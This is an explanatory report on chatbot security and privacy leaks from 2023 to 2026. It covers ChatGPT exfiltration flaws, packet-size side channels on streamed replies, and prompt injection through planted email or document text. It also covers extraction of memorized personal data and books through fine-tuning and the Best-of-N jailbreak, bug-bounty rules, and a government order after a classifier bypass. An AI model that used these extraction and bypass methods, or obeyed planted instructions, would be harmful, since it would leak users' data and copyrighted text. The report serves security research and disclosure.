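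On March 30, 2026, another security company, Check Point, announced that it had found a hidden way to send data out of ChatGPT. A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files without any visible sign. A custom GPT built for the purpose could do the same. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on February 20, 38 days before the announcement. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Patches ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw and Codex GitHub Token Vulnerability* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, but this is only mildly reassuring because victims would have seen no sign of a leak to report.

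TechRadar calls OpenAI's repair a "full fix", which may well be right for that one channel. But an attacker who finds another channel could use much the same kind of malicious prompt.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper may also learn about a conversation without interacting with the chatbot. Chatbots encrypt their traffic, so someone on the same café Wi-Fi or an employee of the internet provider can't read it, but they can see each packet's size and arrival time. Most chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, and some sent each token in a separate packet.

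Suppose a chatbot replies "You should see a lawyer." Each word, with the space before it, is one token, and the full stop is another. The tokens are 3, 7, 4, 2, 7 and 1 characters long. If encryption and other overhead add 50 bytes to every packet, the eavesdropper sees packets of 53, 57, 54, 52, 57 and 51 bytes. Subtracting 50 from each gives the token lengths.

Many sentences fit those lengths. "Let people eat a banana." fits, but a chatbot is much less likely to write it. "You should see a doctor." also fits and is just as plausible, so the eavesdropper can't tell from this sentence alone whether the chatbot recommended a lawyer or a doctor. If the next sentence seems to be about child custody, the chatbot probably recommended a lawyer.

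Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel automated this reasoning in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). They trained one language model to guess the first sentence of a reply from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence using the previous sentence as well. The guessing was easier because chatbots have a recognizable style and often open with the same phrases. An attacker can learn that style by collecting the chatbot's replies to their own prompts.

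The researchers accurately reconstructed 29 percent of the replies and inferred the topic of 55 percent. They counted a reconstruction as accurate if it was very close in meaning to the original, even if some words were wrong. In one example, the chatbot had written about important legal considerations for couples thinking of divorce, and the reconstruction mentioned potential legal considerations for "someone" thinking of divorce. That difference would matter little to an employer or spouse spying on the user. The attack recovers what the chatbot wrote, and the eavesdropper has to infer the user's question from that.

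The weakness affected many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI and Cloudflare, which also hosts language models, responded by adding padding (meaningless data of random length) to each packet. If the packets in the example carried between 0 and 20 extra bytes, a 57-byte packet could contain a token of any length up to 7, and the eavesdropper could no longer find the token's length by subtracting 50.

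Padding did not end the problem. In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained a program to recognize from the sizes and timing of packets whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, a more modest aim than recovering its words. They tested 28 models from major providers, using many differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering and thousands of unrelated questions. For many of the models, the program scored above 98 percent on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates one group from another.

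A high score on such a measure can be misleading if the topic is rare. Suppose an internet provider watches a million conversations and 100 of them are about money laundering. A program that wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others will flag about 10,000 conversations by mistake and find at most 100 real cases. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated how the attack would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many models, the program flagged no unrelated conversations and found 5 to 20 percent of those on the topic. In the example, the provider would find 5 to 20 of the 100 conversations about money laundering, with no false alarms.

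These results come from a simulation, and perfect precision in a test doesn't rule out rare mistakes in real use. The eavesdropper also has to choose the topic in advance and train the program for the model being targeted. These requirements would not deter a government that wanted to know which citizens were asking about a banned protest, and it may already have access to the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses: random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures before publication. OpenAI added random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply. Microsoft judged that the attack was no longer a practical risk with this defense, but it had also adopted the defense in its own products, so an independent test would be more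 convincing.

A vendor could hide nearly everything by sending the whole reply at once, padded to a standard size, but the user would then see nothing until the model had finished. The remaining leak comes from showing text as the model writes it, and a vendor can make that leak as small as it likes if it accepts enough delay and extra data.

### Why some of these repairs last and others don't

The speed of a fix is a poor indicator of how complete it is. Mistral responded to the Imprompter study in half the time OpenAI took to respond to the Parameter flaw, but only OpenAI's fix removed the cause.

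| Leak | Found by | Fix | What the fix left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up cache data, 2023 | No outside researcher credited | Service offline the same day, then patched | Nothing known |
| Specially formed links, 2023 | Independent researchers | Second attempt, after a bypass | Nothing known |
| Outside images, 2023 | Johann Rehberger | Microsoft by May 2023; OpenAI in part, after publication in late 2023 | Some addresses still got past OpenAI's check |
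| Imprompter, 2024 | Two universities | 4 days | The model still obeyed planted text |
| Hidden outbound channel, 2026 | Check Point | February 20, 2026 | Other channels, if they exist |
| Shared links, 2026 | Parameter | 8 days | Nothing known in ChatGPT; MathLive changed 5 days later |
| Token lengths, 2024 | Ben-Gurion University | Padding, around publication | Topic still detectable |
| Packet sizes and timing, 2025 | Microsoft | More padding, before publication | A reduced leak |

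MathLive's keyboard was supposed to accept messages only from its own page. The browser accurately identifies where each message comes from, so a programmer can write a line of code that compares the sender with the permitted site and rejects everything else. The check gives the same result every time, however cleverly an attacker words the message.

BeyondTrust, a security company, found that an attacker could hide computer commands in the name of a branch, a labeled version of a software project, and that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would run them. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on December 16, 2025, and OpenAI had patched it by February 5, 2026, according to The Hacker News. Programmers can prevent this kind of attack by making the program treat everything in a branch name as part of the name, since a branch name never needs to act as a command.

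A language model's input can't be divided in this way. Suppose a woman asks her chatbot to go through her email and deal with anything her accountant needs. Her accountant and a stranger posing as him might both email her to ask for last year's invoices, in identical words, and the chatbot should send them only to the accountant. A chatbot that ignored every instruction in an email would be safe, but it could not do what she asked.

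A program can check the sender's address in this example, but that would not help if the stranger had put the request in a document that the real accountant forwarded. The model has to judge what the woman would want, and it does so with the same weights that process the planted text, so the text can influence its judgment. Developers can train models to resist planted instructions more often, but they have no test that separates all legitimate instructions from all malicious ones, as the check on MathLive's messages does for senders.

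A company can reliably limit what happens after an attacker fools the model. It can keep a chatbot from reading private email and strangers' web pages in the same session, or make it ask the user before it sends anything. It can also let the chatbot open only web addresses that were public before the conversation began, which excludes any address made up to carry someone's secret. An attacker who controls several public pages could still learn something from the order in which the chatbot visits them. The stricter limits also make an assistant less useful, and a user who has to approve every message may soon approve them without reading.

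## Training data extracted from newer models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's filter against repeated words left the memorized text in ChatGPT, so a different method might still extract it. Newer models might have the same weakness, although their developers had added safeguards against copying. Researchers tested both possibilities between 2023 and 2026. They recovered memorized text through the fine-tuning services that vendors sell to customers, and in 2025 they got two leading models to reproduce most of a copyrighted novel simply by asking.

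### Fine-tuning as a second way in

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. A law firm might upload a few hundred of its letters so that a chatbot learns to write in the firm's style. The vendor trains a separate copy of the model and lets the customer send it requests, but the customer never sees the weights. OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues used this service for a second attack on ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it to continue a piece of text, as a model does before alignment training, instead of replying like an assistant. With this attack and the earlier one, they recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), by one of the paper's authors, gives passages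 from New York Times articles as an example. The fine-tuning changed only the attacker's copy of ChatGPT, but that copy contained the same memorized text as the public version because both came from the same original training.

Further training can undo a model's refusals without erasing what it has memorized. For example, alignment training might make a chatbot refuse 99 times in 100 when a stranger asks for a piano teacher's phone number that it has memorized. If the chatbot does begin to write the number, it will probably finish it correctly.

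Now a customer fine-tunes the model on ten questions about other people's phone numbers, each followed by a direct answer. Refusing would raise the loss on these examples, so training makes the model less likely to refuse similar questions, including the one about the teacher's number. The model retains her number because nothing in the ten examples conflicts with it and such a short training run changes the weights only slightly.

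### Recovering personal data with ten examples

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), a team led from Indiana University, tested whether fine-tuning GPT-3.5 could bring back personal data the model seemed to have forgotten. Models often get worse at one task after being trained on others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The team knew that fine-tuning on a few examples could undo a model's alignment training.

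Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then asked for the addresses of 1,000 other people. The model got 699 right. When they used a jailbreak instead, the model usually gave an address but never the correct one. Adding five correct examples to the prompt did not help.

The model may have guessed most of the 699 addresses, since Enron addresses follow a pattern that ten examples are enough to show. Without fine-tuning, it mostly gave addresses at other domains. Li and colleagues had already obtained over half of a smaller set of addresses with a better jailbreak, so it isn't clear how much fine-tuning helped.

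Chen and colleagues tested for this problem on GPT-2. They trained the model on the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia articles until it could no longer produce most of the addresses. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 30 of the original pairs. They did the same with a dataset that linked usernames to social security numbers. The table gives the results for the largest version of GPT-2.

| Data sought | Number sought | Recovered before fine-tuning | Recovered after |
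|---|---|---|---|
| All email addresses in the Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses outside enron.com | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Social security numbers | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The second row suggests that the model got most of the Enron addresses right by following the pattern. A social security number can't be worked out from a username, however, and the model produced about 34 of them after fine-tuning, compared with one before, so fine-tuning did recover some stored data. The researchers had deliberately trained this model on the data, so these rates may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

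Chen and colleagues compared the internal values that the smallest GPT-2 computed for the same names and addresses at each stage, to see how forgetting had changed the model. The Wikipedia training had mainly changed the values in the last layer, while those in most of the earlier layers stayed much the same. Fine-tuning on 0.1 percent of the original pairs brought the last layer close to its earlier state, even for pairs that were not among the examples. Fine-tuning on invented pairs did not have this effect.

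The researchers also tested LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, through Microsoft's Azure service. It gave no correct Enron addresses, even after 100 examples. They thought Meta had probably left the emails out of the training data, since the company said it had removed sites known to hold a lot of personal information. If so, that is encouraging, because omitted data can't be extracted. But a model that had learned the address pattern should still have guessed at least a few addresses correctly. Perhaps the small version they used did not learn it.

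Chen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service, and OpenAI acknowledged them. The researchers said neither service had an effective defense, and that fine-tuning LLaMA-2 had cost less than $20. They recommended that vendors inspect the examples customers upload. OpenAI already checked uploads in an experimental service for GPT-4, but other researchers had got past the check by mixing in irrelevant examples. Such a check is also hard to get right because ten names with email addresses could easily be a company's staff directory.

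### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and Yale, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They did not fine-tune the models, which would have made them different from the products that the public uses. They ran the tests from August to September 2025 through the interfaces that vendors offer to programmers. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. The researchers chose mostly books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

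The procedure had two phases. In the first, the researchers took the opening sentence or two of a book and divided it into a beginning and an ending. They gave the model the beginning and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. They then calculated

score = (longest run of words shared by the reply and the true ending) / (number of words in the true ending)

and went on only if the score was at least 0.6. If the true ending had 25 words, the reply had to contain 15 of them in a row. In early trials, the second phase had not worked when the score was lower. The researchers did not count this match as extraction, since many people could complete the first line of a famous novel.

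Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a published jailbreak called Best-of-N, in which a program resends the same instruction with random changes to its spelling, capitalization and word order until one version works. Enough attempts will usually get past a refusal, as with requests for a system prompt.

In the second phase, a program repeatedly asked the model to continue until the model refused or indicated that the book had ended, or until the program reached a fixed limit on requests. The researchers supplied only the book's opening words, so the model generated all later text by continuing from its own output.

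### Measuring how much of a book came out

The researchers used a measure called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which joins up long matching passages and ignores short ones. A model that reproduces a long book usually makes small mistakes, so if they had required an exact copy, one wrong word could have kept a whole chapter from counting. If they had counted every short phrase in common, any two English novels would have seemed to overlap.

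A program first finds runs of words that match the book exactly and come in the same order. It joins two neighboring runs if no more than two words separate them, then discards anything under 20 words. Next it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything under 100. In both rounds the gaps in the book and in the output must also be nearly the same length. Then

nv-recall = (matching words in the remaining passages) / (words in the book)

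Suppose a model is asked for a 10,000-word novella and produces four stretches that resemble it:

- It copies 70 words correctly, replaces the next six with six of its own, and copies another 60. The program joins the two runs in the second round and counts 130 words, leaving out the six that differ.
- It copies 12 words in the middle of an invented scene. The program discards them in the first round.
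- It copies 90 words on their own. These survive the first round but not the second.
- It copies 2,370 words without a mistake, and the program counts them all.

The total is 2,500 words, so nv-recall is 25 percent. The 102 discarded words may well have been memorized too, but the researchers preferred missing some copying to counting coincidences as copying.

The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a book of about 77,000 words.

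| Model | Jailbreak attempts | nv-recall | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini reproduced a passage of more than 9,000 words from its training data almost verbatim, without a jailbreak. The longest passage extracted in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT was several hundred words.

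Claude also reproduced at least 94 percent of each of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are in the public domain. But most of the experiments extracted 10 percent of a book or less. With the romance novel *The Duchess War*, extraction failed in the first phase for every model. The researchers mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorized, so the same method would probably extract even less of an ordinary book.

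GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent is still about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, because the model refused to continue when the chapter ended. The researchers extracted more when they started again at each chapter and repeated requests that GPT-4.1 had refused. The 4.0 percent therefore reflects where the refusals began, and GPT-4.1 may have memorized much more of the book.

The table does not rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the length of replies and other settings separately for each one, and each figure comes from a single run. They did not try the jailbreak on Gemini or Grok, where it might have raised the results. They say they are not claiming that Claude memorizes more than the others or that GPT-4.1 is safer.

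As a check, the researchers also tried to extract a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. As expected, the attempt failed in the first phase. This check doesn't test the second phase, but a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of a novel's words in order without having been trained on it.

### Safeguards and disclosure

The vendors had safeguards against copying. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers changed its settings and reworded their request. Claude refused some requests for longer replies but not for shorter ones. Checking each reply separately is a weak defense against someone who collects a book in hundreds of small pieces, none much longer than a quotation in a review. A vendor could instead track how much of one book a customer has received.

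On September 9, 2025, Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and said they would publish after 90 days, following Project Zero's practice. All but xAI acknowledged the report, according to the paper. On November 29, the researchers noticed that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. They don't say why, and vendors regularly retire older models. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some systems, which the researchers don't name.

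The researchers published in January 2026 and released the full output only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. All four models date from 2025, and these percentages are a poor guide to how much text a newer model would reproduce. Newer models may have memorized the same books if developers trained on those books again, but vendors can add stronger filters.

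### A dispute over five-word matches

In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues) reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The study covered 81 books by 47 authors.

The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each excerpt. They fine-tuned a model on some of the books to turn the summaries back into the original text. Then they gave it summaries of excerpts from other books and generated 100 replies to each. A customer could fine-tune a model in much this way for an innocent purpose, such as building a writing assistant that expands an outline into a scene.

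A model fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. The longest unbroken passage was over 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well on *The Handmaid's Tale*, the only book used for this comparison. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories worked much less well. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on text from the model's original training restores access to other text from that training.

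Cooper disputed the headline figure in September 2026. Liu and colleagues had counted a word of the book as covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that appeared in any reply. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A five-word run such as "at the end of the" could occur in almost any novel. Such runs were also more likely to turn up because the 100 replies to every summary added up to about 100 times the length of the book.

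Cooper's second objection is that the summaries may give away the wording. Liu and colleagues excluded runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but this can miss wording taken from the summary. Suppose a novel contains the words "locked the back door and walked down to the harbor", and its summary contains "locks the back door and walks down to the harbor". A model that only changes the summary to the past tense will match ten words of the novel in a row. Because the changed verbs leave no run of five words in common with the summary, the program counts all ten words as memorized.

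The usual way to measure such errors is to run the whole procedure on books published after the model was trained, which it cannot have memorized. Cooper complained that the team had not done this. The comparison with machine-written stories left the size of the error uncertain, since GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on those stories. Liu and colleagues treated that score as almost no extraction, although a similar score elsewhere in the paper would have meant that a fifth of a book was memorized.

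Cooper co-authored both the books study and the 2025 paper on fine-tuning, so he has a stake in how researchers measure extraction. But the current version of the paper by Liu and colleagues supports much of his criticism. It includes the breakdown by length that Cooper had said was missing. In the tests on unrelated authors, average coverage was 48.5 percent. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 percent of that coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6 percent. Multiplying the averages suggests that long runs covered about 3 percent of a typical book.

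By the paper's count, runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, well above the average. Runs of that length would meet the usual standard. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in leading models.

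The current version also estimates how much coverage occurs by chance. Liu and colleagues compared books with the text that fine-tuned models had generated for other, unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1 percent. That is nearly a third of the 35.2 percent average they found when testing models on books by the same author used for fine-tuning. The estimate may be too low, because summaries of an unrelated book can't reveal the wording of the book being tested. The researchers argue that the summaries had little influence, since the overlap between a summary and its excerpt hardly predicted the length of the longest match a model produced. This supports their argument for long passages, but not for the short runs that make up most of the coverage.

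The dispute has less effect on the paper's evidence about alignment training. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after that training, so Liu and colleagues tested the two versions on the same books. The earlier version reached 92 percent coverage and produced passages of up to 2,680 words. The aligned version reached between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, in some cases no better than chance. After fine-tuning on Murakami, its coverage rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Even allowing for considerable error in the measure, these results agree with what Nasr and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023.

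Liu and colleagues used the extracted text to investigate where the models had got the books. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two large collections of web text, and 80 of the 81 books were in well-known pirated collections. The researchers took this as strong circumstantial evidence that developers had trained on complete pirated copies. But when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13 percent of those passages were missing from the web text. The web could therefore have supplied most of them, although a developer may still have used whole books.

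The fine-tuned models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one the summary described. For *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced text from the same excerpt. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in a novelist's style could therefore publish that novelist's sentences without intending to or knowing it.

Liu and colleagues did not release their fine-tuned models or the extracted text. In their ethics statement, they call disclosing the weakness necessary but do not mention reporting it to the vendors in advance. They also do not give the cost of the experiments. Cooper had brought up the cost by email before publication, and later estimated that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. Someone who paid this would get scattered passages, and would need a copy of the book to write the summaries and put the passages in order.

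### Why courts care about extraction

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Extracting training text from a model is evidence against that claim, at least for the extracted passages. How much that evidence matters depends on whether a court is asking what the model contains or what it gives to users.

In the United States, a company can defend unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy harms the market for the original. In June 2025, federal courts in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training a language model on books could be fair use, with limitations. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. A future plaintiff with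 such evidence might get a different result.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a society that manages music rights, a German court found that both a model's output and the text memorized in its weights can be infringing copies, according to Ahmed and colleagues. They wrote in January 2026 that an appeal was under way. If higher courts agree, a filter that keeps protected text out of a chatbot's output will not be a complete defense, because the copy in the weights will remain.

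The High Court in London decided the other way in November 2025 in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image-generating model. It found no infringement because the model did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that the court might have ruled differently if Getty had shown that the weights contained copies. A developer that trained its model in a country with permissive laws could then be liable wherever it distributed the model.

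They also compare chatbots with Google Books, which scans whole books but shows readers only short extracts. An American appeals court accepted this practice in 2015, partly because Google protected the full scans well. If users can easily get whole chapters out of a chatbot, a court may decide that the developer has not protected its copies well enough. The effort required could matter. A publisher would find it easier to complain about Gemini, which produced three quarters of a novel for $2.44 after a plain request, than about GPT-4.1, which took more than 5,000 jailbreak attempts to produce one chapter.

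The vendors can reply that nobody reads *Harry Potter* this way. The books study, quoting earlier work, agrees that there are easier ways to pirate a book. That is a reasonable answer about lost sales, but it does not help a vendor if the court decides that the weights are themselves a copy.

Cooper decided to criticize *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* publicly after hearing from plaintiffs and would-be plaintiffs who wanted to cite it in court. If they present 85 to 90 percent as the share of a book that a reader could get from a chatbot, the defendant's experts will easily show that it isn't. The experts would find the long passages much harder to rebut.

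## Reporting channels and legal protection for researchers, 2023 to 2026

A company that runs a chatbot decides which flaw reports it will accept, what it will pay for them and what the finder may say in public. OpenAI's first reporting rules, in 2023, covered ordinary security bugs but left out most flaws in the model itself. Researchers who tested chatbots anyway could lose their accounts, and some feared that a company would sue them.

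### OpenAI's first bug bounty

On April 11, 2023, three weeks after ChatGPT leaked users' chat titles, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty program with rewards of $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programs, handled the reports and payments.

The program did not accept jailbreaks. OpenAI explained that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", TechTarget reported at the time. A flaw in the model's output qualified only if it also verifiably affected the security of an OpenAI service. For example, a researcher could claim a reward for getting ChatGPT to run code outside its sealed test environment, but not for getting it to write malicious code.

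OpenAI asked people to report jailbreaks through a feedback form instead. In a version of the rules that seems to predate March 2025, OpenAI also gave an email address for research papers and said it might, in very limited cases, reward academic work on model safety or training data disclosure. The word-repetition attack of 2023 would have fit that exception better than the main program.

OpenAI required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until it authorized release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Researchers who found a flaw in ChatGPT still needed OpenAI's permission to publish after 90 days, whereas Google's Project Zero publishes when its own 90-day deadline expires.

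OpenAI promised safe harbor to researchers who followed its rules. They had to use only their own accounts, and if they came across other people's data, they had to stop, report it and delete their copies. The promise also covered research on model flaws, including jailbreaks, even though the bounty program excluded those findings.

### Contracts, account bans and computer law

Chatbot users agree to terms of service, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs violates the developers' usage policies. A graduate student who asks a chatbot 500 times for help with a poison, to measure how often it refuses, breaks the same rule as someone who intends to use the poison. Unless the company has promised otherwise, it can ban her without going to court. She then can't finish the experiment or check later whether the company has fixed the problem. The company could also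 sue her for breach of contract.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. A company might argue that anyone who breaks its terms of service has exceeded their access. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a police sergeant who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money had not broken the act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. But the court left open whether a contract can close part of a computer or whether only a technical barrier can.

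The student who types requests into her own account is therefore in a fairly strong position under this law, stronger than that of a researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's conversation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also concerns security flaws, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's biased or dangerous answers count as security flaws.

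Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include the software behind a chatbot. Researchers worried that a company might treat a filter or an account restriction as such a measure, and bypassing it as a violation.

### The 2024 call for a safe harbor

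In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that AI companies' terms and enforcement were discouraging safety research. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.) Some researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or take legal action against them for doing or publishing this research. The paper had 23 authors, several of whom had attacked chatbots themselves, and a machine learning conference published it that summer.

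Alongside their paper *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues released an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. A student who tests a chatbot with questions about poisons needs protection from suspension as much as from lawsuits, because an automatic system that counts forbidden requests will flag her long before any lawyer hears of her.

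More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed the letter. They complained that research on model trustworthiness lacked the legal protection that security research had. Some of the organizers' allies raised this with the US Copyright Office.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201. It consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Security researchers already had an exemption. The new petition asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including research on outputs that are biased or sexually explicit or that infringe copyright.

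Petitioners must show it is more likely than not that Section 1201 is harming lawful uses of copyrighted works or probably will harm them, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics wrote a letter in August 2024 citing the 350 signatures as evidence that researchers were holding back. They added that the Office had granted related exemptions in the past without requiring lawsuits or threatening letters as proof. This suggests the petitioners had few of either, although fear of a lawsuit can stop research as effectively as an actual lawsuit.

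The NTIA supported protection for this research, but on October 25, 2024, the Copyright Office announced that it had denied the exemption. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important. But she found that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. If a company bans a researcher from its service, for example, an exemption from copyright law would not restore her account. Perlmutter thought that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address the problem. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), another official, Suzy Wilson, explains that the Office took no position on the research itself.

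The Office did clarify that the techniques used in AI trustworthiness research do not violate Section 1201, as the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked it to confirm. Researchers therefore don't need an exemption to use these techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win. But researchers were still exposed to bans and contract claims, which had probably been the larger risk. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

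### OpenAI's bounties for selected flaws

OpenAI raised the top reward in its security program from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to CyberExperts' *OpenAI's Six-Figure Bug Bounty*. Few findings will earn that much. Parameter, for example, earned $5,000 for a shared-link attack that took over users' accounts.

OpenAI then began to pay for some jailbreaks, but only by invitation. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical weapons risks. A team that used several prompts to get all ten answers could earn $10,000. OpenAI ran a similar contest for GPT-5 that September, and one for GPT-5.5 with five questions in April 2026.

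In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into a permanent private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone may apply, but OpenAI chooses who takes part, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026), so participants could not publish even the fact that the model had failed.

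OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of flaws that may not count as security vulnerabilities but could still cause harm, including prompt injections that make a user's AI agent leak data or do something harmful, and outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500, and the program mostly follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty.

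A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time. A vendor has good reason to want reproducible results, since a model may respond differently to the same input, but this threshold excludes some dangerous flaws. If a hidden instruction in an email works 40 percent of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users of the agent can expect to steal data from about 400 of them.

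OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty still excludes jailbreaks. The company may make exceptions for flaws that directly harm users and have a definite fix, but not for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine.

OpenAI also keeps jailbreaks out of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives known software flaws standard ID numbers. Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Many of the ChatGPT flaws that outsiders have reported would therefore have no CVE entry, and anyone counting them has to rely on researchers' blogs and the press.

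### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5, the public version, used filters called classifiers to block requests and replies that could help a cyberattack.

Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A report of this reached the US government. Anthropic does not say in its published accounts whether Amazon had told it first.

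On June 12, the government used export control rules to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

Accounts differ on what led to the order. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials acted after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written on the day of the order, mentions no such request and says the government's letter gave no specific details. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied but objected that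 withdrawing models over findings like this would essentially stop the release of new models if the same standard applied to everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given the Amazon researchers anything they could not have got from other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

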